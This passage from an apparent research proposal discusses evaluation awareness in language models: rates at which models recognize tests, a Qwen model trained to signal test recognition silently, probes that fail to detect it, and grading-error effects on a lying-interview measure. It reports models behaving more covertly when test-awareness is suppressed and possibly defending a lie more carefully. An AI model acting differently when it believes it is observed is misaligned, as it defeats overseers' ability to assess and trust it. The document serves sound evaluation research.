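A model may answer differently when it suspects a test than when it believes a developer needs the truth. Strong models now often voice this suspicion. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found it in the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model being tested appeared to recognize the evaluation.

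Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterward, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A researcher who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

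Asking afterward may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have before. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its response whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in words. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal state, and none reliably predicted the symbol. Researchers running the experiment therefore can't count on these methods to remove the affected runs.

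Researchers disagree about how much a model's recognition of a test matters. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert behavior, and adding such reasoning reduced it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which adding or removing this reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The effect probably varies with the model and the task.

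Recognition would cancel out of D if it affected all four cells equally, but that seems unlikely because an instruction to defend a false fact is a clue. In Morales and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's output sometimes raised the possibility that the instruction to lie was a test of its safety guidelines. A model that suspects this might confess more often, or it might treat the interview as a game and defend the lie more carefully.

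The interview's format could also reveal that it is a test. Donnelly and colleagues' model produced its symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, but in at most 0.2% of runs on two agent benchmarks. The symbol may miss some suspicions, since the original model voiced suspicion in 13.5% of runs on one of those benchmarks. Still, ten quiz-like questions in a row look more like an exam than a developer's check of some work.

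Basing the case files on real jobs would help reduce suspicion of a test. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. That rate was far lower than in Apollo's scenarios, although the tasks and settings differed. After each interview, the researchers could ask a separate fork whether it had suspected a test, then compare the rates across cells. If the false arm suspected a test much more often than the honest arm, even a large D would be hard to interpret.

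### Mistakes in grading

Random grading errors make a real difference look smaller. If graders miss 10% of contradictions and wrongly flag 5% of consistent answers, the false arm's true rates of 20% and 30% appear as 22% and 30.5%. The honest arm's 5% appears as about 9%, and D shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. *Telling FIBS* estimates an error rate of 0.74% for its labels, which would raise the requirement only from 365 to about 390 independent questions. That error rate comes from comparing the labels with the judgments of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so it misses any mistakes the two have in common.

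Errors that differ between cells are worse, because they can create an effect that isn't there. Graders might find more contradictions in answers to strange questions because those answers are longer. They might also look harder once they guess that a report is false. Keeping the log from the graders, whether people or models, makes guessing harder, and questions with numerical answers let software do much of the comparison. To check how the graders handle the rest, the researchers could insert answers with known contradictions into all four cells and see whether the graders find the same share in each.
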